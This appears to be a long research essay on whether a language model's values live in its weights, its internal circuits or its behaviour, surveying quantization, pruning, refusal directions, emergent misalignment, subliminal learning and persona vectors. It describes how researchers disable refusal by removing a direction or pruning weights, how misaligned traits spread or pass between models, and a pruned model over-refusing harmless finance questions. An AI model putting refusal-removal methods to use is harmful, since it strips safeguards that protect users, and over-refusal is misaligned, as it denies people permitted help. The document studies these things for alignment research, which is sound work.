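# At which level of description do a neural network's values survive perturbation?

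## Levels, values and perturbations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Researchers can describe a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, in at least three ways. They can list its weights, identify the internal computations and patterns those weights produce, or record what the model does. Each of these *levels of description* keeps some facts about the network and ignores others. People also ascribe values to these models, such as a concern for honesty or a reluctance to cause harm. Which level those values belong to is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one, because researchers can disturb a network at one level and check what stays the same at another.

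A company might download Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights Google publishes, and round the weights to 4 bits each before using it to answer customers. By Google's figures, the model needs about 70 gigabytes of memory at the standard 16 bits per weight and 17.5 at 4 bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 combinations and four bits only 16, so the rounding changes almost every weight. Yet the company will probably still call the model honest or cautious, as it did before. If the rounded copy has the same values as the original, that is not because it has the same weights.

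Results on a similar model are mixed. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) applied two 4-bit methods to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The copies kept practically all of the original's score on factual knowledge and 99 to 100 per cent of its score on ethics tests, but only 68 to 77 per cent of its score on fairness tests. One copy also scored lower on safety. Whether the model's values survived therefore depends on which of these scores is used to measure them.

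### What the levels are

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In simplified form, a layer computes *h* = *f*(*Wx*), where *x* is the list coming in, *W* is a grid of weights, *f* is a fixed function and *h* is the list going out. The weights (or parameters) stay the same for every input. The numbers in *h* are *activations*, which the network computes for each input and then discards. Early layers tend to detect simple features and later layers combine them into more abstract ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

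Circuits and representations are levels of description between the weights and the behaviour. A *circuit* is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. A *representation* is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept or trait, and researchers often model it as a single direction. We can picture *h* as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions and a direction as an arrow in that space. The distance of *h* along the arrow then measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations on requests the model refuses, then subtract the average on requests it answers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of such methods, Naseem (2026) warns that the network may not use all the information that can be read from its activations. To show that it uses a piece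 of information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes too.

Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the network's predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples. Alignment training is fine-tuning that aims at acceptable conduct, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people prefer. No one writes a value into a particular weight at any stage. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that current alignment methods work by changing the data a model trains on, and so shape its internal structure only indirectly.

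Different training stages can produce different representations. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through 25 stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity to the mature version was already 0.87, where 1 means the same direction. Fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it unchanged. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.16 to its nearest forerunner in the pretrained model, so alignment training had created most of it.

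### What "values" can mean, and what researchers measure

*Values* here are lasting tendencies to favour some outcomes or actions over others across many situations. A *disposition* is a narrower tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually specify a disposition by its stimulus conditions and its characteristic manifestation. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. In this sense, a value is a broad and stable family of dispositions, and no finite set of prompts can cover all of it.

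Many researchers use "values" in a weaker sense. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' preferences bias their factual answers, uses the word for preferences that reflect general principles. It infers these preferences by asking the model or observing its behavior, and does not claim that they hold outside its own tests. That caution is reasonable, because *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the task a model was doing, such as writing a news article rather than a video script, shifted its preferences far more than rewording the question did. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) accordingly treats a model's values as a distribution rather than a point. If values vary this much in an unperturbed model, a study of a perturbed one has to show that the change it reports exceeds the ordinary variation.

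Most experiments measure one of five stand-ins.

The most common measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to compute but crude. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, regardless of whether the reply was coherent or harmful. A badly damaged model that produces gibberish would therefore count as no longer refusing, so the study added a second score for harmful content. A model's refusals can also differ from what its judgement would predict. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model may internally classify a request as harmless and refuse it anyway. Reblitz-Richardson found that an internal edit that disabled refusal in OLMo-3 cut the refusal rate from 25 per cent to zero but left moral judgement almost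 unchanged (0.73 against 0.75). This separation may not hold for every model, since Llama's refusals in the same study seemed to draw on broader moral content.

Tests of *moral judgement* come closer to what people mean by values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. It found that, relative to the human baseline, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Such judgements can be easily changed. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed some models' answers about banning a controversial user from a platform. Scoring items one at a time also doesn't show how a model ranks conflicting values, so Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond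 Value Benchmarks*, had 12 models sort 140 moral statements against one another. The wording of the prompt still notably affected the result.

*Stated preferences* are what a model reports when asked, and they predict conduct poorly. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire items into about 2,300 realistic requests for advice. Many of the 25 models tested endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Even when Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits peculiar to language models instead of using one written for humans, its scores correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. A better method is to make models act on their stated choices. *AI Revealed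 Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose.

*Personality scores* have the same weakness, but more severely. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, correlated scores on the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits, with behaviour in four tasks across 11 models. Only three of the 88 correlations were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Answers to narrower questions about what the model intended to do in the task correlated much more strongly with behaviour (an average of 0.40 on three of the tasks), but mainly when the question and task were in the same conversation. The model could then read its earlier answer, so it may have been staying consistent with that text rather than showing a lasting trait.

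The last stand-in is *broad misalignment*, bad behaviour across many unrelated topics. Researchers often produce it deliberately through *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. Broad misalignment covers more behaviour than refusal does, but a single score doesn't show which values changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the average score on a moral-foundations test went from −0.32 to 0.00 when models became misaligned and back to −0.24 after corrective training, but the score for respect for authority hardly changed at either step.

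### Ways of disturbing a network

A *perturbation* is a deliberate or incidental change to a network's weights or activations. Five kinds matter most here.

- Weight noise adds a small random number to each weight, and the change persists for every later input.
- Activation noise adds random numbers to the activations while the network runs. The weights stay as they were.
- Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits, so that nearby values round to the same number. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, compare it to saving an image with fewer colours.
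- Pruning sets some weights to zero, either to shrink the model or to test what those weights do.
- Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, without further training. One common ingredient is a *task vector*, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning, which one can scale and add to another model.

The perturbations in this list can also be divided into undirected changes and changes aimed at a chosen behaviour. Random noise and compression for size are undirected. To make an aimed change, someone locates the weights or the direction that a behaviour relies on and alters those. A behaviour can survive an undirected change but not an aimed change of the same size, because the undirected change is spread over many directions. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Random noise of total length *s* has a typical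 component of only *s*/√*d* along that direction, which is a sixty-fourth of *s* when *d* is 4,096. An aimed change of the same length can lie entirely along it.

An undirected perturbation can still favour some behaviours over others. Many compression methods use a sample of text to decide which weights matter most, and the choice of sample can favour a behaviour without anyone intending it. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B scored 55 per cent on school mathematics instead of 37. Quantization during training, which Google offers for Gemma, is even less neutral, because the weights adjust to the rounding as it happens.

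### The perturbation test

The test is to change a network's lower-level details and check whether a higher-level property persists. Let *w* be the original weights, *w′* the perturbed weights and *V* the measured property. If *V*(*w*) = *V*(*w′*), then none of the details that changed is necessary for *V*.

Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for the underlying idea that many different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state. Hilary Putnam brought it into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. The usual example is pain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* also uses. If creatures with very different nervous systems can all be in pain, then pain is not identical to any one kind of brain state. In a more radical version, a single system realizes the same state in physically different ways at different times. The company's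 compressed model resembles that version, except that the old and new weights can exist side by side.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists, among the early criticisms of multiple realizability, the objection that supposedly different realizers may have something in common. That objection applies here, because rounded weights are close to the originals. Surviving quantization shows that values don't depend on the fine digits of the weights, which is much weaker than showing that they don't depend on the weights at all. Two networks that reached the same behaviour from separate training runs would be a stronger case. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that the resulting networks may compute their answers differently and diverge on new inputs. Two networks that agree on the tested prompts may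 therefore still have different dispositions.

The measure has to be fine enough to register a change. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, classified each of six models as one of 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Compression to 4 bits left the type unchanged in four or five of the models, depending on the method. A drift towards a common default could look like persistence here, because four of the six had the same type before compression and all six had it at 2 bits. Averages can also hide changes. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), 4-bit compression worsened three models' general text prediction by less than 3 per cent, but the models began giving stereotyped answers to 2.5 to 5.6 per cent of the test items they had previously answered without bias.

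The test's main limit is that values that survive one kind of perturbation may not survive another. In the *UNICOMP* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99 to 100 per cent of its ethics score under 4-bit quantization, but 72 to 82 per cent under a form of pruning that zeroes two weights in every four. Calling values "robust" therefore means little without stating the kind and size of the perturbation. A perturbation strong enough to destroy the model's ability to use language will also destroy its values, so a failure of that kind does not show where the values were.

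### Four positions

On the weights view, a model's values are properties of its weights, which training changes and the developer ships. The circuits view places them in the computations and representations that the weights form. On the behavioural view, values are patterns in what the model does and would do across situations. A further view, causal emergence, is that causal relations can be stronger between broad, higher-level states than between the detailed states beneath them, so values may play a causal role that no list of weights captures.

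These positions give different answers when one level changes and another does not. A network's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed if someone adds noise to the activations, or just puts the model in a different context.

| Position | Weights change, behaviour does not | Behaviour changes, weights do not |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The values have changed, and some untried situation should reveal it | The values are the same and only the circumstances differ |
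| Circuits and representations | The values are the same if the structures behind them survived, and not if the network now gets its answers another way | The values may be intact but blocked, which the activations should show |
| Behaviour | The values are the same | The values have changed, if the shift lasts across many situations |
| Causal emergence | The values are the same, and the higher-level state accounts for behaviour better than the exact weights do | A higher-level state has changed, and accounts for the new behaviour better than the individual activations do |

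The weights view is hard to refute because its defender can always point to a situation that nobody has tested. It becomes testable once the defender specifies how large a change in the weights should affect which behaviour.

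## Values as properties of the weights

The simplest argument for the weights view is that training changes nothing else. If fine-tuning makes a model flatter its users less, the new version runs the same code with different weights. Developers store, ship and protect these weights as a file, and a copy behaves like the original on anyone's hardware. So if the model has values, copying the file seems to copy them.

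A network's weights, together with its input and any random choice between words, determine everything it does. That includes its values, but also its spelling and its knowledge of chess openings, so this alone does not show that values are properties of the weights. A person's atoms likewise determine that person's honesty, yet few people would call honesty a property of atoms. A defender of the weights view has to either tie particular tendencies to particular weights or show that networks with the same weights share something that networks with merely similar behaviour do not.

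### Pruning as a probe

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues pruned models, deleting weights to find which ones harmful-response generation depends on. They scored it from 0 to 1 by how specific and useful a model's answers to harmful requests are once its safeguards no longer stop it. Harmful-response generation is closer to an ability than to a value.

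The team first collected harmful answers from a version of each model with its safeguards disabled. For each answer they computed the loss *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. They then gave every weight *W* a signed importance score:

*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows. To a first approximation, setting the weight to zero changes the loss by −*I*. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of −0.2. Its score *I* is −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer roughly 10 per cent less probable. A single real weight usually has a far smaller effect. The sign matters because some weights make harmful answers less probable, and a score without a sign would not distinguish them from weights that make such answers more probable.

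Many weights that support harmful answers also support harmless ones, since both need grammar. The team therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and removed the highest-scoring ones from the list. For Llama-3.1-8B, they began with the top 0.004 per cent of weights for harmful answers and dropped any that were also in the top 0.07 per cent for ordinary tasks. Across the models, this left about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

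Setting these few weights to zero sharply reduced harmful responses in Llama-3.1-8B and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The team tried eight ways around the safeguards, and in one of the hardest tests Llama's score on new requests fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so the pruning weakened the ability but did not remove it. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68 to 64 per cent. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, and deleting the weights ranked next on the list reduced harm less than deleting the top ones.

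The effect also held across topics. For example, weights that the team identified from answers about malware also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the team had removed every example that belonged to both categories. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with the weights for trivia. This is encouraging for the weights view, because a value is supposed to be a broad tendency rather than a list of separate habits.

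Pruning also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance from 2 per cent to 70 per cent. Orgad and colleagues attribute the increase to these questions' similarity to requests that the model had learned to refuse.

### What training does to these weights

To check whether the method would isolate whatever ability it targeted, the team used it on factual knowledge. Trivia scores fell, but the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method did not separate the weights for factual knowledge from the rest. It did separate the weights for harmful generation, and the team attributes that separation to alignment training.

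OLMo-3's successive training stages made it possible to test this. The table gives the largest reduction in the harmfulness score that pruning achieved while lowering the trivia score by at most five percentage points.

| OLMo-3 7B after | Cut in harmfulness | Cut with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – |
| Long-context training | 70% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
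| Training on preferred answers | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

The right-hand column is more informative. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning seemed to work well, but mainly because the pruned model refused more. Most of the benefit disappeared once the team disabled refusal. Pruning damaged the production of harmful text itself only after training on preferred answers. The later stages also involved more training of every kind, so the comparison cannot show that preference training was the cause. Mistral-7B-Instruct gives that explanation some support, because it had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and pruning achieved a cut of only 12 per cent in the harder test. Model size also mattered in the Qwen2.5 family, where the team could not separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters and separated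 it best at 14 and 32 billion.

In 2024 Boyi Wei, who also worked on the pruning study, and other colleagues had already estimated that under 3 per cent of weights contributed to safety. Their estimate covered the weights behind safe behaviour, while the pruning study's 0.001 per cent covers those behind harmful answers, so the smaller figure is not simply a more precise estimate.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety in directions of weight change rather than in individual weights, and did not find it there. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. Compared with random directions, the main ones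 made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective. When the team mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed those directions from the resulting change, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. They concluded that the model is sensitive to any change along these directions, and that the directions have no special connection to safety.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tens of thousands of scattered weights may not show up among the main directions of a change to billions of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues also studied models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, and at those sizes Orgad and colleagues found that the separation in Qwen2.5 was absent or came with drawbacks. Still, proponents of the weights view cannot assume they will find a distinct region for every model's safety training.

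### Pulling related abilities apart

A model given a harmful request can generate harmful content, refuse, recognize that the request is harmful, or explain why it is. Neuropsychologists call it a *double dissociation* when one injury destroys one ability and spares a second, while another injury does the reverse. Orgad and colleagues report this pattern for harmful generation and refusal. Deleting the generation weights left the models able to refuse, and deleting a different set disabled refusal but left harmful generation intact.

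The other two abilities separated less neatly. Without its generation weights, Llama still explained harms well, scoring 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. It also still flagged nearly every harmful request, but it now flagged 32 per cent of harmless ones too, up from 2 per cent. Pruning to disable refusal damaged explanation more. After one version of that pruning, a Qwen model objected to a request for help with cyberattacks because the attacks would be expensive and time-consuming. The ability to state reasons against causing harm might therefore depend partly on the weights that produce refusals.

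The team also measured broad misalignment in an experiment on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, scored the weights on the resulting bad answers, and deleted the weights responsible from the original model. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the pruned model learned to give the bad advice just as well as before but misbehaved much less on unrelated topics. Deleting weights identified from one kind of bad advice often reduced the broad misalignment caused by the others too. Other researchers have found shared directions in the activations for the same phenomenon. Deleting the harmful-generation weights instead helped only occasionally, so harmful generation and emergent misalignment seem to depend on mostly different weights.

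This is the study's most interesting result for the question of values, because the pruning changed how far a tendency spread without changing whether the model could act on it. The evidence on harmful generation is weaker. When the team deleted the generation weights and also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense, and a model that can no longer write a usable harmful answer may still favour giving one.

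### Traits that pass between copies

*Subliminal learning* supports the weights view in a different way. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pass on a trait through data unrelated to it. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered out everything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the owl. This experiment measured only a trivial stated preference, but the team also found that misaligned behaviour can pass between models.

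*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main result, but found that the strength of the effect depended on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, did not show the effect.

A trait passes from teacher to student mainly when both models have the same starting weights, which matters for the weights view. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen2.5 model with a preference for cats. The Qwen2.5 student named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern for skills, using a teacher that was good at counting letters and its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, reached 59.8 per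 cent accuracy at counting letters in the best setup, a gain of 32.5 points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.8 before training.

A short argument about gradients explains why shared weights should help. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, develop a detailed version, and its core is as follows. Let teacher and student both start from weights *θ*. Training moves the teacher by a small step Δ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then shift by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a grid of numbers that gives the sensitivity of each output to each weight. A student at *θ* that takes one step towards matching those outputs moves by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive step size and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the two steps is

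Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*|*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever Δ changes the unrelated outputs. If Δ improved the teacher at some task, the student improves at that task too. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the product is no longer a square and the overlap can have either sign.

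*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument covers only the first small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their student saw only random noise and learned to match three spare outputs that the teacher's own training had not used. It reached 55 per cent accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Its updates were positively aligned with the gradient for the digit task in 78 per cent of steps, though the average alignment was tiny (a cosine similarity of 0.0075). When the researchers removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the spare outputs equally well. The experiment tested a skill, not a value, but it shows the mechanism operating beyond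 the first step.

Three later findings limit what subliminal learning can do for the weights view.

Shared weights help a student acquire its teacher's preference but are not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models from the Pythia family, which exist in versions with different random starting weights and different orders of training data. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two shared their random starting weights but not the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 47 per cent and 6 points. When they shared neither, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. In a variant where the student learned from the teacher's full word probabilities instead of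 its number lists, students of the same model had no consistent advantage.

The trait also seems to pass from teacher to student as a pattern in the activations. In the original owl experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the other models and differed only in its instructions, so the gradient argument, which starts from a change in the teacher's weights, doesn't directly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such instructions shift the teacher's activations along roughly one direction, and that fine-tuning gives the student a closely matching one. When they replaced the component of the student's activations along that direction with the original model's, the student lost more than half of its acquired preference. In their account, the trait passes poorly between different models because those models represent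 the same concept differently. If so, shared weights matter only because they produce shared representations, which favours the circuits view.

Finally, the acquired preference can be very narrow. Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so low-rank adaptation is not essential. But Nief and colleagues also found that one Qwen student named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 13 per cent when given none. The untrained model's rate was 9 per cent. A preference that depends so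 heavily on the opening instructions is at most a disposition and not yet a value.

### Different weights, same function

The strongest objection to the weights view in its plain form needs no experiment. Consider a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output:

*y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 5*f*(−*x*)

Here the first hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has −1 and 5. Swapping the two units gives the first −1 and 5 and the second 2 and 3. This changes all four numbers in the list of weights, but the formula is the same sum in a different order, so the output is identical for every possible *x*. A layer with *n* hidden units has *n*! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units, and the layers of a language model have thousands of units.

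Swapping is a large change to *w* under the perturbation test, but it leaves every behavioural *V* exactly as it was. Quantization, by contrast, shows only that values can survive small changes to the weights. Because the swapped network behaves identically in every possible situation, the defender cannot give the usual reply that some untried situation would reveal a difference. Values therefore cannot depend on which number is in which position.

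Other changes preserve a network's function only approximately, and they give some idea of which features of the weights matter. In *Only relative ranks matter in weight-clustered large language models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) first simplified Llama-3.1-8B by sorting the weights of each grid into groups and giving every weight in a group the same value. They then replaced the 32 shared values in one grid in the middle of the network, keeping each weight in its group. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They repeated the experiment on two smaller models.

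| Change to the 32 values | Llama-3.1-8B | Compressed Llama, 3B | SmolLM2, 135M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.08 | 12.32 | 27.52 |
| New random values, original order kept | 9.17 | 12.46 | 28.35 |
| New random values, order not kept | 9.76 | 20.98 | 43.92 |
| Original values, fully shuffled | 20.67 | 460.2 | 3,151 |

Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that the relative order of the weights matters more than their size. The network tolerates new weight values as long as the strongest connections remain the strongest. Part of the reason is that the next layer usually rescales its input. If every weight in a grid changes from *w* to *aw* + *b*, with *a* positive, all the outputs stretch by the same factor and shift by the same amount, and a later normalization step removes most of the stretch and the shift.

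The evidence for order is good but not as clear as the paper's title suggests. The replacements that kept the order also changed the grid less overall, so some of the difference may come from the size of the change. In Llama, doubling the weights in the grid, which keeps their order, raised perplexity to 9.59, about as much as breaking the order while keeping the signs (9.56). One transformation that preserved the order but badly distorted the spread of the weights sent perplexity above 1,100. The most important limitation is that perplexity measures language quality. The experiment shows which features of the weights a model needs to predict text, but the model's honesty or caution may depend on different ones. The 4-bit models discussed earlier, for instance, gave more stereotyped answers even though they predicted text almost as well as before.

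### Necessary parts

Linking a tendency to particular weights doesn't show that the tendency is located there, just as silencing a radio by pulling its fuse doesn't show that the music is in the fuse. Orgad and colleagues write that their result "establishes necessity but not sufficiency". If they keep only the weights they identified and delete all the others, the model collapses, because producing a harmful answer also requires whatever the model needs to produce any answer.

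The deleted weights were necessary for harmful answers only as long as the model received no further training. When the team fine-tuned the pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, the models largely regained the ability to produce harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the form of a harmful reply without any usable content. Fine-tuning either restored the deleted weights or changed other weights to serve the same function. In both cases, the network must have kept most of what it needed in the weights that were not deleted.

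Another result in the study is harder to reconcile with the weights view. The team disabled refusal both with their own method and with the one from 2024, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights. The effects on behaviour were similar, yet in Llama the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02 per cent. If deleting either of two almost entirely different sets removes refusal, then refusal is not located in either set. It is more natural to read both as parts of a larger mechanism that can be broken at several points. The team also found that the refusal weights from the 2024 method had their effect within five to seven consecutive layers, while no comparably short stretch of layers accounted for harmful generation. Both findings concern how weights work together, which a list of important weights does not show.

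A defender can accept much of this without claiming that a value is located in 40,000 particular weights. A moderate version of the view holds that some weights matter far more than others to a given tendency, and that training determines which ones. The pruning results support this version well for harmful generation and broad misalignment, but it remains untested for a concern for honesty or any other value in the full sense.

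### Values as properties of equivalent weights

The best reply to the swapping argument is to attribute values to a whole class of equivalent weight settings rather than to one exact setting. Two settings are equivalent if the network computes the same function with either. The swapped network is in the same class as the original, so it has the same values. Small perturbations such as rounding change the function slightly, so settings near the class must also count, as long as the measured property stays within its ordinary variation.

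It is hard to decide how large the class of equivalent networks should be. If any two networks that compute the same function are equivalent, the class includes networks that compute it in completely different ways internally. These networks share only what they would do in every situation, which is how the behavioural view defines values. A narrower class might include only networks that differ in how their hidden units are labelled. These share every connection and intermediate step, so the weights view becomes hard to tell apart from the circuits view.

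The weights matter in their own right only in how a network responds to further training. If a hidden unit's function *f* passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling the unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's outputs. But it does change the gradients, so the same fine-tuning would affect the original and rescaled networks differently, and they could end up with different behaviour. Swapping units has no such effect, because ordinary training treats all hidden units in a layer alike. A swapped copy of Qwen2.5 should therefore learn a preference for cats from the number lists just as the original does, while a rescaled copy might learn it faster or slower.

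The view that values are properties of the weights is most defensible if a model's values include how firmly it would hold to them under training. Two networks that behave identically today can then have different values because their weights differ. This version also fits subliminal learning, where shared weights help predict how training will change a model rather than how it behaves now. But it makes the claim much narrower, since a company that never retrains the model it deploys would have no reason to care which of the two networks it had.

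## Values as properties of circuits and representations

On the circuits view, a model's values are structures that its weights form, such as a direction in the activations or a group of components that work together. The weights matter because they produce these structures, and different weights could produce the same ones. The evidence for this view is strongest where separate changes to the weights produce the same internal structure and that structure both predicts and controls a tendency. Researchers have found all of this for broad misalignment, with important exceptions, and parts of it for refusal and personality traits.

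### Finding and testing a direction

Researchers find the direction for a trait in the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting one average from another:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Researchers then intervene to test whether the network uses this direction. *Steering* replaces *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model generates text, where *α* sets the strength and a negative *α* steers in the opposite direction. They can also remove the component of *h* along *v*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* points along the first axis, removal leaves (0, 4).

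The direction *v* is sufficient for the trait in the tested setting if adding *v* produces the trait, and necessary if removing *v* eliminates it. Both tests need a comparison with a random direction, because any large enough change disrupts a model.

Some directions predict a trait better than they control it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells, who found this for the Big Five personality traits.

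### Refusal

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models it covered. Removing that direction often led models that had refused nearly all harmful requests to comply, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

Later studies found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In one model, Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs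 were close to perpendicular.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. As steering strength rose, refusals of harmful and harmless requests increased together until the model refused almost everything. The style of the refusals differed by direction. One produced terse expressions of confusion, another produced moral objections, and a third made the model stress that it was not human.

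To explain this, the team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The 11 directions shared a core set of features but also drew on others specific to a style or subject. This is evidence against the simplest version of the circuits view, in which each tendency has one direction. It fits a version in which refusal is a structure with a common core and each measured direction is a different mixture of its parts.

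### Character traits and the Assistant

Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the method to character traits in 2025 and called the results *persona vectors*. To produce the contrast, researchers give the model one instruction that induces a trait and another that inhibits it (*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, 2026). According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can use the vector to monitor a trait or to suppress one that fine-tuning has introduced.

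The same trait can behave differently in different models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits and found that some behaviours had an ordinary persona direction in one model but were tied to safety in another, where the standard procedure could not recover them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a chatbot's activations that corresponds to its default character. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, these averages varied mainly along a direction from fantastical characters to roles that resemble a helpful assistant, and the default character lay close to the assistant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default character minus the average over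 the other roles.

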